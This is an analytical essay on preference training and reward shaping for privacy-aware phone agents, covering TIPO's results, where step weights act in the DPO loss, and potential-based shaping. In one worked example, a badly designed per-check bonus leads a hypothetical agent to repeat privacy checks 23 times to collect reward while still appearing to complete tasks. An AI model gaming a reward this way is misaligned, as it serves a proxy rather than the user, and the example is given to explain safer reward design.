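| Imitation only | 65.17% | 35.60 | 37.04 | 38.12 | 32.38 | 36.86 | 59.26% |
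| DPO | 65.34% | 28.20 | 14.81 | 35.67 | 46.67 | 31.94 | 59.26% |
| Gate alone | 65.26% | 29.84 | not reported | 41.20 | not reported | 35.52 | 59.26% |
| Weights alone | 65.59% | 40.54 | not reported | 37.32 | not reported | 38.93 | 62.96% |
| Full TIPO | 65.60% | 42.85 | 29.63 | 49.59 | 15.71 | 46.22 | 66.67% |

These numbers are reasonable evidence for the method. The five existing preference methods all produced fewer protective actions for privacy-first users than imitation alone did, scoring between 17.26 and 29.02 against 35.60, even though the preference pairs were meant to teach those actions. TIPO is the only preference method in the comparison that improved on imitation here, and it did so without reducing step success, which hardly differs among the trained versions.

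For utility-first users, protective actions fell from 46.67 under DPO to 15.71, and convenient actions rose from 35.67 to 49.59. The agent had therefore not simply learned to be more cautious with everyone by refusing and logging out wherever possible.

Lin and colleagues' ablation, which removes one component at a time, suggests that the two components help different users. Adding the weights to DPO raises the privacy-first protective score by about 12 points but the utility-first convenient score by less than 2. Adding the gate to the weights raises these scores by a further 2 and 12 points or so, respectively. The hand-written scores therefore seem to account for most of the extra protective behaviour, and the gate for much of the remaining gain in compliance.

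The protective score for utility-first users fell sharply, which is a little surprising because the gate removes direct evidence that these users do not want extra protective steps. Perhaps the agent learned enough from screens where the two personas make opposite choices, or perhaps learning to imitate placeholders had done more damage than losing that evidence did. The ablation does not report this score for the partial versions, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

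### Two results that compliance hides

The untrained model has a compliance score of 40.72, higher than weights alone and all five existing preference methods, but it doesn't adapt to the user. It takes convenient actions for both personas, so it scores 65.31 on the utility-first half of the average and only 16.13 on the other half. Lin and colleagues guard against this by also reporting non-compliance, the average of the two scores that should be low. The untrained model does very badly on that measure, at 83.73. TIPO has the best result at 22.67, compared with 30.74 for DPO.

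That average obscures an increase in risky actions for privacy-first users. Compared with DPO, TIPO raised the protective score for these users from 28.20 to 42.85, but it also raised the score for risky actions from 14.81 to 29.63. The agent refused and logged out more often, but it also took more of the actions these users wanted it to avoid. The paper's discussion of its results does not mention this increase.

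Subtracting the risky score from the protective one gives a crude comparison. For privacy-first users, the difference is 13.4 under DPO and 13.2 under TIPO, so there is no net gain. For utility-first users, the convenient score minus the protective score rises from −11.0 under DPO to 33.9 under TIPO. These differences are weak evidence, because each score is relative to a different set of actions in the recordings, and one risky action may matter more to a user than several protective ones. TIPO also does better than imitation alone on both privacy-first scores. Still, its clearest advantage over DPO is for the users who care less about privacy, which is odd for a method that emphasises privacy-critical steps.

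The gate may explain the extra risky actions, since it removes the signal against those that appear only in the rejected run. The weights could also explain them, because a table that gives high scores to refusals and logouts, and low or no scores to other ways of exposing data, would concentrate the training on refusals and logouts. Both explanations remain guesses without the risky-action scores for the two partial versions.

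### A test set of perhaps 27 tasks

Lin and colleagues do not give the size of the test set, but their percentages suggest it had 27 tasks. All eight persona-distinction scores in the main comparison equal 13, 16, 17 or 18 out of 27. The paper also reports TIPO's distinction scores for three groups of tasks, which are 66.67%, 80.00% and 62.50%. The only division of 27 tasks that fits these scores and gives 18 successes in total is 4 out of 6, 4 out of 5 and 10 out of 16. Weighting the groups' protective scores by 6, 5 and 16 gives 42.84, almost exactly the reported 42.85. The same weights give a step success rate of 67.0% instead of the reported 65.6%, so the inference is not certain. A test set of 54 tasks would also fit the percentages, though that would be more than a third of the data.

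If there were 27 tasks, TIPO distinguished the personas on 18 and DPO on 16, a gain of two tasks. Weights alone reached 17, as did two of the existing preference methods. If DPO and TIPO were equally good and disagreed on exactly two tasks, both disagreements would favour TIPO one time in four by chance. If they disagreed on more tasks, a net gain of two would be even weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues give one figure per method and no error bars. Adding the usual error bars would not be a safe remedy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula usually understates the uncertainty badly on small test sets.

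The unfavourable result calls for the same caution, because the risky-action scores of 14.81 and 29.63 correspond to 4/27 and 8/27, so a few tasks could account for the doubling. The larger shifts, such as the fall from 46.67 to 15.71 in unwanted protective actions, are harder to dismiss, but it would take repeated training runs to know how stable they are.

The protective score for privacy-first users varies by type of task. It is 96.89 on account and file management, 49.84 on browsing and 23.33 on transactions such as purchases and bookings. Lin and colleagues explain that the personas differ clearly in file tasks, where one saves a document locally and the other uploads it to the cloud. In transactions, the personas mostly follow the same path and differ in whether they accept recommendations or reuse stored information.

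This explanation fits the formula, which gives no weight to a step without a score difference. A rule can easily assign opposite scores to a local save and a cloud upload, but a rule for a soft trade-off is harder to write. The highest score would then be based on five tasks, and the lowest on sixteen. However, there are no corresponding figures for DPO, so the table may not be the cause, and transactions may just be harder.

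### Privacy categories and exposed data

The study uses written rules for each persona to guide annotators, other rules to assign the scores behind the weights, and predefined categories of protective and convenient behaviour to determine the final measures. The evaluation also uses a fixed set of prompts to judge whether actions are equivalent, with manual checks on a sample. The paper lists neither the scoring categories nor the evaluation categories, so readers cannot tell how far they overlap. If both count refusing a permission as protective, training on the scores will raise the evaluation results whether or not the refusal helped anyone.

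This is a valid test of whether the agent learned the designers' idea of privacy, but it cannot show whether the agent exposed less personal data. Training and evaluation are both based on the planner's written steps, so there is no record of what an app would have received. If the planner refuses location access and then enters a home address in an optional field, the refusal raises the protective score, but the address affects the result only if one of the predefined categories covers it.

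In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured agents' privacy behavior more directly. They built ten mock apps that log every edit an agent makes to a form, even if the agent never submits it. They gave five models 300 tasks and checked the logs for unnecessary permission requests, personal details entered in promotional boxes, and optional personal fields that the agent filled in.

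The last of these was the most persistent failure across the models. The agent already has the information and types it into a box that the task does not require, so no permission dialog is involved. A scoring table built around permissions, tracking and logouts could fail to change that behaviour. The apps also let Tang and colleagues spot agents that looked careful only because they failed before reaching a sensitive form, so they count how often an agent both completes the task and stays above a privacy threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of tasks but met both conditions on only 47.2%, while Kimi K2.5 completed 65.2% and met both on 45.2%.

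Lin and colleagues present TIPO as a way to align an existing agent with a user's preferences, not to improve its abilities in general. They suggest it could also serve users who differ in cost sensitivity, risk tolerance or accessibility needs. Each use would need its own recordings and scoring table. A designer could probably list the actions that save money about as easily as those that protect privacy, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

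## What weights do inside the preference loss

A designer who gives "refuse location access" a large weight and scrolling a small one presumably expects training to change the refusal more. Whether it does depends on where the weight appears in the loss and when training stops. Both factors matter even for a single comparison between two actions in the same state.

### One comparison, two places for the weight

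Let D be the difference between the log-ratios of the two actions, ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. It is 0 at the start of training and grows as the policy shifts towards the first action. Suppose a share p of raters prefer the first action. With the weight inside the sigmoid function σ, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{in}}(D) = -p\log\sigma(w\beta D) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w\beta D)$$

Its slope is wβ[σ(wβD) − p], which is zero when σ(wβD) = p. If the weight multiplies the whole loss instead, the slope is wβ[σ(βD) − p], and the weight has no influence on where it reaches zero. Writing logit(p) for log(p/(1−p)), the inverse of σ, the two optima are

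$$D_{\text{in}} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{w\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

Take p = 0.8 and β = 1. With the weight inside, the optimum is D = 1.39 for w = 1 and D = 5.55 for w = 0.25. If the reference policy chose between the two actions evenly, the trained policy would pick the first one 80% of the time at full weight and 99.6% of the time at quarter weight. Training therefore moves the step the designer marked as less important four times as far. With the weight outside, the trained policy would pick the first action 80% of the time at either weight.

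The weight w appears only multiplied by β, so a weight inside the sigmoid gives each step its own β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. At a heavily weighted step, a small change in the policy is enough to match the raters' 80% preference, so training stops there.

In many agent datasets, though, the labels never disagree. In the data that Lin and colleagues used for TIPO, which also has its weights inside the sigmoid, the user's persona fixes every label. Then p = 1 and the loss has no finite optimum, because a larger D always lowers it. The weight affects only how fast D grows. The push on D is wβσ(−wβD), which with β = 1 starts at 0.5 for w = 1 and 0.125 for w = 0.25. At D = 4, the push is smaller for w = 1 (0.018) than for w = 0.25 (0.067), because the full-weight comparison already assigns 98% probability to the correct ranking, while the quarter-weight comparison assigns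 only 73%.

The following table shows the total effect of these pushes if each update acts on D directly. Training time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | D for w = 1 | D for w = 0.25, inside | D for w = 0.25, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 37 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 3.9 |

The effect of an inside weight therefore depends on early stopping, which means ending training before the loss has stopped falling. The heavily weighted step has moved further until time 37, as the designer intended, but the lightly weighted step is ahead after that. A designer who chooses the stopping point by the success rate on held-out tasks could reverse the ranking without changing the scoring table.

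How soon this happens depends on β. With β = 0.1, the two steps draw level at D = 35 instead of 3.5, and reaching that point takes a hundred times as long. A short run with a small β probably ends well before then, so the weights act roughly as intended. But a step's log-ratio is a sum over its words, so a long message can reach that point sooner than a single tap.

### Why loss weights fade

In the last column of the table, by contrast, the weight is outside, and the lightly weighted step never overtakes the other, but the gap between them levels off near log 4, or 1.39. Both values keep rising, so the weight matters proportionally less and less.

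*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found the same fading in real networks. Image classifiers were trained to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with the loss on one class multiplied by factors down to 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the classifications had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine starting points, which removes some randomness. Fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases gave the same pattern.

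Their explanation starts from a result about linear classifiers. If a boundary separates the two classes perfectly, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up the parameters. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the one with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, which weighting their losses does not change. Large neural networks can usually fit their training data perfectly too, so Byrd and Lipton expected a similar result for them and found it.

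L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' effect because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result almost as troubling as the fading of the weights' effect, because the strength of a class weight then depends on a regularisation setting chosen for unrelated reasons.

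Later work supports the finding but narrows it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of why the effect diminishes. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from that account that weights can still affect how well a model generalises, partly through the margin, when training stops after finitely many steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with 500 passes, and the effect again disappeared.

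Preference training usually stops much sooner. The main experiments in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, made a single pass over about 60,000 pairs. Weighting the loss from outside will therefore normally have some effect, but its size depends on the length of training as well as on the weights.

Inside weights should not fade in this way. For a linear model, multiplying a comparison's score by w is the same as moving the example, which also moves the widest-margin boundary. With unlimited training, a comparison with weight w needs a margin 1/w times as large as one with weight 1. In the invented TIPO example with κ = 2, the logout had a weight of 0.0625 and the refusal a weight of 1, so the logout would need sixteen times the refusal's margin despite its lower weight. A comparison with a weight of exactly 0 would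 need no margin. Real networks are not linear and real runs are short, but designers should still be wary of treating a weight near zero as almost the same as zero.

### What cancels over many steps

In ordinary DPO, a whole trajectory goes into one comparison, and it is not obvious that adding up log-ratios is legitimate when the agent acts many times. The identity from Rafailov and colleagues, βρ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) for the ideal policy, shows why it is. (V again includes the drift penalty.) In the sum over a trajectory of T steps, each V appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

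$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\rho_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V(s_0)$$

The value of the final state is zero because no reward follows it. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, so V(s_0) cancels between them and only the difference in total reward remains, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. (An older result about added rewards, potential-based shaping, rests on the same cancellation.)

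The result of an action on a phone is uncertain, so the identity contains the expected value of the next state instead of its actual value. Each step then leaves a term for good or bad luck, which averages out over many runs but not within a single pair.

Unequal weights break the cancellation even without luck. Multiplying each step by w_t gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\beta\rho_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t r_t - w_0V(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(w_{t-1}-w_t)\,V(s_t)$$

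The last sum is a remainder that depends on which states the run passed through. Where the weight rises from one step to the next, the state in between lowers the run's score more the higher its value is. The start state's value also no longer cancels between the two runs if their first steps have different weights.

This example compares two invented bookings, with β = 1 and a starting value of 8. In run A, the assistant opens an app that has location access off. In run B, the app has location access on, and the assistant turns it off before the app collects anything. The user is indifferent between the runs, and each earns a single reward of 10 at the end. The designer gives the permission step a weight of 3.

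| Step | Weight | Run A | Log-ratio | Run B | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Open app, access off | 9 − 8 = 1 | Open app, access on | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| 1 | 3 | Check permissions | 9 − 9 = 0 | Turn access off | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| 2 | 1 | Book the table | 10 − 9 = 1 | Book the table | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Plain sum | | | 2 | | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 2 | | 10 |

The state after step 0 is worth only 5 in run B because the reference policy rarely turns access off, and departing from that policy incurs the drift penalty. With equal weights the runs tie, which matches the user's indifference. With the step importance weights, run B leads by 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance that the user prefers it. The weights therefore make getting into a privacy problem and fixing it score far better than avoiding the problem.

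In DPO, the immediate effect of training is to steer the agent away from such problems. The labels are split evenly, so a prediction of 99.97% is badly wrong, and the next update makes run B less likely. That update pushes three times as hard against turning location access off as against the other steps. The weight that the designer added to stress this action therefore makes the agent less likely to take it than the ideal policy would be.

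A more charitable reading of the same loss is available. Suppose the weight depends only on the state, and let the drift penalty in each state be w(s) times its usual size. The ideal policy under that penalty satisfies

$$w(s_t)\,\beta\rho_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with V now counting the weighted penalty. The values cancel again, and what remains is the user's original, unweighted preference. On this reading the weights leave the preference alone and change how closely the policy must follow the reference at each step, just as in the single comparison. The designer has asked for caution about changing the permission step, when the aim was probably to have it changed first.

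Scoring tables usually depend on the action as well as the state, which leaves a small extra term at every step. This term is β times the difference between the average weight of the actions the policy might take and the weight of the action it took. With β = 0.1 and weights between 0 and 1, the term is at most 0.1 per step, but it could add up to a significant amount over 30 steps.

### Weights that fall with time

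One way to avoid the remainder is to choose weights for which the values still cancel. If a user discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the identity becomes r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and weights of γ^t make the sum telescope exactly. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use this to derive a version of DPO for chat models with a weight for each token. They were motivated by a comparison of three chat models before and after DPO. The early tokens had changed most, and the models were already predicting later tokens with probabilities of up to about 0.9.

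The derivation does not justify most scoring tables. When a weight rises from one step to the next, it corresponds to a discount factor above 1, as if the future counted for more than the present. This happens in any table that puts a critical step after neutral ones.

Shao and colleagues report large gains over DPO, but part of those gains comes from a smaller effective β. With γ = 0.98, the weights in a 500-token answer average 0.1, so β = 0.1 acts on average like β = 0.01. Their appendix includes DPO at both values. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent.

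| Model | Before training | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | γ = 0.98, β = 0.1 | γ = 1.01, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 40.1 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 53.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12B | 47.7 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 48.1 |

The decay improves on DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points at β = 0.1 but by only 2.7 to 4.8 at β = 0.01. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, the decay at β = 0.01 beats DPO by 2.1 points for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma but trails it by 1.3 for Mistral. The decay itself therefore accounts for some improvement, but less than the headline figures.

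The last column supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues take the poor results for γ = 1.01 as evidence that stressing later tokens is harmful. But weights that grow by 1% per token average about 29 over 500 tokens, so they also keep the policy very close to the reference. The scores are about what one would expect from a barely changed model.

A further experiment isolates the effect of β, perhaps unintentionally. Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt instead of the answer. This multiplies every weight in a pair by the same number, so its only effect is to lower β, by more for longer prompts. The change raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.2 points for Llama, 4.4 for Gemma and 2.8 for Mistral. A fair comparison between a weighted and an unweighted loss therefore needs either matched average weights or a separately tuned β for each.

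### DMPO and its experiments

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) derive falling weights differently in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* and test them on agents. They argue that ordinary DPO is unsuited to multi-turn tasks because a state-dependent term does not cancel. That is fair when the environment is less predictable or rewards are discounted, but too strong when each action has only one possible result and future rewards count in full, since the terms then cancel.

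DMPO, the method from Shi and colleagues, changes the drift penalty. It compares the two policies' *occupancy measures* rather than their choices in each state. An occupancy measure is how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The term that normalises this distribution is the same for all states. To make it cancel between runs of different lengths, they also divide each run's score by the sum of its discount factors.

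The chance of reaching a given step is the product of the probabilities of all the actions up to it. An early action therefore contributes to the occupancy of every later step, and collecting those contributions gives its weight:

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

For γ = 0.9 and five steps, the weights are about 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As γ approaches 0, only the first step counts. As it approaches 1, the weights fall in a straight line (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), so no choice of γ gives the equal weights of ordinary DPO. The designer chooses only γ, and so can't give more weight to the particular actions that matter. This is a drawback for the phone assistant, because a logout at the last step of a 30-step errand has a weight of 0.005 when γ = 0.9.

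Shi and colleagues concede that the derivation isn't exact. An agent's state contains its whole history, which limits the occupancy measures a policy can produce, and these may not include the ideal one. They describe DMPO as a good approximation and doubt that any loss could be exact in general for such environments.

The tests used two 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. Experts produced the preferred runs, and models trained to imitate them produced the rejected ones. In the first experiment, many of the rejected runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The scores are average rewards over three random seeds.

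| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by a point or two. Plain DPO leads in the other two, both on familiar ALFWorld tasks, and its 4.1-point lead with Llama 2 is the largest difference in the table. Results vary little between seeds, but each test set has only 134 to 241 tasks, so even that lead amounts to about six tasks. Shi and colleagues also tuned DMPO's extra parameter over ten values, and tuning alone can produce small gains. The results suggest that DMPO does no harm on average and perhaps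 helps slightly.

Cleaning the data had a bigger effect than changing the loss. When Shi and colleagues removed the noisy rejected runs, DMPO's score with Llama 2 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks rose from 0.619 to 0.724. With the cleaner data, DMPO also beat their rerun of ETO, the DPO-based method of Song and colleagues, which scored 0.685. DMPO and ETO scored nearly the same on WebShop (0.701 and 0.698) and on new ScienceWorld tasks (0.617 and 0.611).

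On WebShop, both models did best with a small discount factor γ when the rejected runs were noisy and with a larger one when they were clean. When a failed run degenerates into repetition, there is nothing useful to learn from its later steps, and a small γ keeps those steps out of the loss. The best weights therefore reflected the quality of the rejected runs more than the importance of early actions in the task. A designer would be mistaken to carry a value of γ over from one dataset to another as if it depended only on the shopping task.

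In a test with Mistral on ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the noisy runs got longer, but DMPO's did not. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the division by length. The falling weights could equally be responsible, because DMPO changes both.

### A weighted drift penalty

Huang and colleagues derive a weighted DPO loss from an objective that subtracts a drift penalty from the reward, with a separate weight for each token in the penalty. They scale the weights to average 1 within each response, which avoids confusing the effect of the weights with that of β, as happens in the decay results.

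They also acknowledge that the policy is freer to change at unimportant tokens and more constrained at important ones, as the single comparison shows. They admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that the policy is most likely to over-optimise at the important tokens because those tokens dominate the implied reward. This is a reasonable argument for a designer who fears that the agent will exaggerate the scored behaviour, but it is of little use to one who fears that the agent will not learn the behaviour at all.

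The derivation is approximate, because the weights depend on the whole response and not just on the text so far. Huang and colleagues bound the distance between the policy they derive and the true optimum of their objective. If δ is the largest deviation of any weight from 1, C the largest log-ratio of any token, and L the typical response length, the bound comes to roughly

$$2\sqrt{\delta\,C\,L}$$

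The bound limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of responses. This distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With C = 1 and responses of 270 tokens, that requires every weight to be within about 0.001 of 1. In the paper's own data, the heaviest token in a preferred response typically has about 33 times the average weight. The bound shows that nearly equal weights do little damage, but it gives no useful limit for weights that vary enough to be worth using.

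Huang and colleagues obtain the weights by asking the model which of two responses is better and measuring the attention from its verdict to each token. Words such as "Yes", "No" and "True" rank highest. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method scored 60.8 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval against 49.0 for DPO, but 52.1 against 54.0 on Arena-Hard. With a less heavily trained version of the model, it scored 21.6 against 22.9 on AlpacaEval, but 49.7 against 38.5 on Arena-Hard. The weights improve the average score across benchmarks, but it is hard to predict from these results where they will help.

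### Comparing steps in different states

Methods that compare single steps avoid summing over a run, but they still rely on state values cancelling. The values cancel in the first comparison of this section because both actions were available in the same state. Once two runs have diverged, the actions at matching positions belong to different states, whose values no longer cancel.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, work out the correction for text, where the state is everything written so far. In the notation used here, the optimum becomes

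$$D = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta} + \log c_t$$

where c_t depends on the two states and not on the actions. It is less than 1 when the preferred response is already in the better state, which reduces the credit that goes to its next token. Although Nguyen and colleagues call this factor a weight, it shifts the comparison by a fixed amount and leaves its scale unchanged, so it does something that no entry in a scoring table can do.

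TIPO compares aligned steps without such a correction. Suppose the privacy-first run refuses location access and later logs out, while the other run grants access and stays logged in. The first run is already better for this user before the logout, but the uncorrected comparison still counts the whole preference as evidence for logging out.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the correction either with a small added network or from the distance between the policy and the reference in each state. With Llama 3 8B, the two versions averaged 70.4 and 70.5 on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.2 for DPO. Fixing the correction at 1 gave 68.4, so the estimated correction accounts for about half of the improvement over DPO. These are single-response tasks, and the method still assumes that a label on the whole response applies at every position in it. That assumption is much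 harder to accept for an agent whose two runs differ at two steps out of thirty.

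## When step bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged

In online training, a designer can stress a step by adding a bonus to its reward. Researchers call this *reward shaping* and usually use it to speed up learning when the task's own reward comes late. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a bonus equal to the change in a fixed score of the state never affects which policies are best. Any other bonus makes the wrong policy best in some environment. The proof uses the same cancellation that allows DPO to add up log-ratios over a trajectory.

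### The theorem and why it holds

Let Φ(s), the *potential* of state s, be any function that gives each state a number. Potential-based shaping adds this bonus when the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential could be a careful estimate of progress or a random number for each state. In the discounted sum over a run of T steps, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel, which leaves

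$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term vanishes if the final state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the task never ends, the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen (2016) adds in a set of slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

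Conversely, a bonus that does not have the potential form changes the best behaviour in some environment. Suppose that, from any given state s, every possible continuation collected the same total bonus C(s). That total would equal the next step's bonus plus γC(s′), so the bonus would be C(s) − γC(s′), which is the potential form with Φ = −C. A bonus without that form must therefore have some state from which two continuations collect different totals. If the agent has to choose between those two, and the task's own reward is higher for the one with the smaller total bonus, but by less than the gap between the bonuses, the agent makes the wrong choice.

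### What "necessary" means for one environment

Ng and colleagues call the potential form necessary in the sense that other bonuses may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A bonus without the potential form therefore fails in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's. For example, if the task's reward already penalises sharing the user's location by 5, an extra 0.3 for refusing access does not change the best policy.

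Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a single known environment. A changed reward R′ keeps the same best policies if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the originally best actions and for no others. Many more changes meet this condition than have the potential form. To verify it, however, the designer has to know the best action in every state, and a designer who knew that would not need the bonus.

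Most designers know only part of how their environment works. The original proof that safe bonuses must be based on potentials assumes that any state might lead directly to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that ruling out some transitions usually doesn't make other bonuses safe. Potentials are still required as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining transitions happens. The phone assistant's designer is in roughly this position, knowing that the home screen never leads straight to a confirmed booking but not what each app does after each tap.

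### A bonus for checking privacy settings

Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for finishing an errand and loses 0.1 for each step, with no discounting. The errand takes four steps, and checking the app's privacy settings takes two more. The designer wants the assistant to check more often and adds a bonus of 0.3. The table gives the total reward for four ways of behaving, with a limit of 50 steps.

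| Behaviour | No bonus | 0.3 for every check | 0.3 for the first check | 0.3 as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish without checking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check once, then finish | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Check 23 times, then finish | −4.0 | 2.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| Check 25 times, never finish | −5.0 | 2.5 | −4.7 | −5.0 |

If every check earns the bonus, each one gives a net gain of 0.1. Without a step limit, the agent never needs to finish. With the limit of 50, its best plan is to check 23 times and complete the booking at the last moment. A designer who looked only at the completion rate would not notice the repeated checks.

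If only the first check earns the bonus, the agent checks once in every task, even when the app has no settings worth checking. Let v be the value of a check in the task's own reward. The agent should check when v is above 0.2, the reward lost by taking the two steps. With the one-time bonus, it checks whenever v is above −0.1, even when the check does slight harm.

The designer sets the potential Φ to 0.3 in every state after the first check, and to 0 before the check and at the end of the run. The agent gains 0.3 when it completes the check, gets nothing for repeating it, and loses 0.3 when the run ends. This final deduction is the only difference from the one-time bonus. The agent checks when v is above 0.2, as it would without a bonus.

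### Safe shaping cannot teach a new preference

A potential-based bonus is strictly a learning aid, because it doesn't change which policy is best. For the same reason, a designer can't use it to express a value that the task's own reward leaves out. If that reward gives the agent no reason to check, a designer who wants checks anyway has to change which policy is best. Step weights that do this lose the theorem's guarantee, which covers only bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged.

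This may be a good trade. The designer could also put the value into the task's reward, for instance by subtracting 0.5 whenever an app ends up with a location it did not need. The best policy would then include the check in any app where it prevents this, and a potential could help the agent learn to do so. This helps because the designer has to say which outcome matters, and users can usually judge outcomes more easily than a table of actions.

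Preferences between whole runs also cannot reveal such potentials. Skalse and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, even unlimited comparisons of complete runs leave two parts of the reward undetermined: any potential that has the same value in all starting states, and any reward for transitions the agent can never reach. Comparisons of fragments can reveal a potential, because a fragment that ends right after the privacy check still includes the 0.3 that the rest of the run would cancel. A designer who fits rewards to judgements of short clips could therefore mistake a sense of progress for something the user values in itself.

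### Weights as added rewards

Multiplying a step's reward r by a weight w is the same as adding a bonus:

$$w\,r = r + (w-1)\,r$$

Multiplying a reward r by a weight w is the same as adding a bonus of (w − 1)r, so the theorem covers multiplied rewards too. In general, this bonus does not have the potential form. For example, two runs of two steps each might start in the same state, one with rewards of 1 and 5 and the other with rewards of 3 and 2. The first run is better by 6 to 5. With a weight of 3 on the first step and 1 on the second, the totals become 8 and 11, so the second run scores higher. The weights added 2 to the first run and 6 to the second, whereas a bonus based on a potential that is zero at the end would have added the same amount to both.

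Multiplying step rewards by weights leaves the best behaviour unchanged if every step has the same positive weight, because this only rescales the total reward. The best behaviour also stays the same if the weighted step earns the same reward in every run. The most common example is a step that always earns nothing. Many agents receive no reward until the end of the task, so multipliers on the earlier steps have no effect on their rewards.

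Weights on advantages are safer than weights on rewards. Multiplying advantages by positive weights leaves the best action's advantage at zero and the others negative, so if the advantages are exact, using the weighted values as rewards satisfies Skalse and colleagues' condition with Ψ = 0. But a weight of zero makes a bad action look as good as the best one. If the advantages are estimated, a large weight also magnifies errors that can let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

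### Dividing up a fixed return

Another safe way to give some steps more reward than others is to move reward within a run while keeping the total fixed. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) does this by training a network to predict a run's final return from what has happened so far, then giving each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of an errand and 0.8 after the assistant refuses location access, and the errand then succeeds with a return of 1. The refusal receives 0.3 and the later steps receive 0.2 in total. The first step receives the initial 0.5, so the rewards still add up to 1. If the booking fails after the refusal, the later steps receive −0.8 and the total is 0, the same as without redistribution.

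Skalse and colleagues' results imply that RUDDER's redistribution of reward is a form of potential-based shaping. Two reward functions that give every complete run the same return differ only by a potential that is zero at the start and by rewards for unreachable transitions. In RUDDER, the potential is essentially the predicted return, and the state includes the history of the run.

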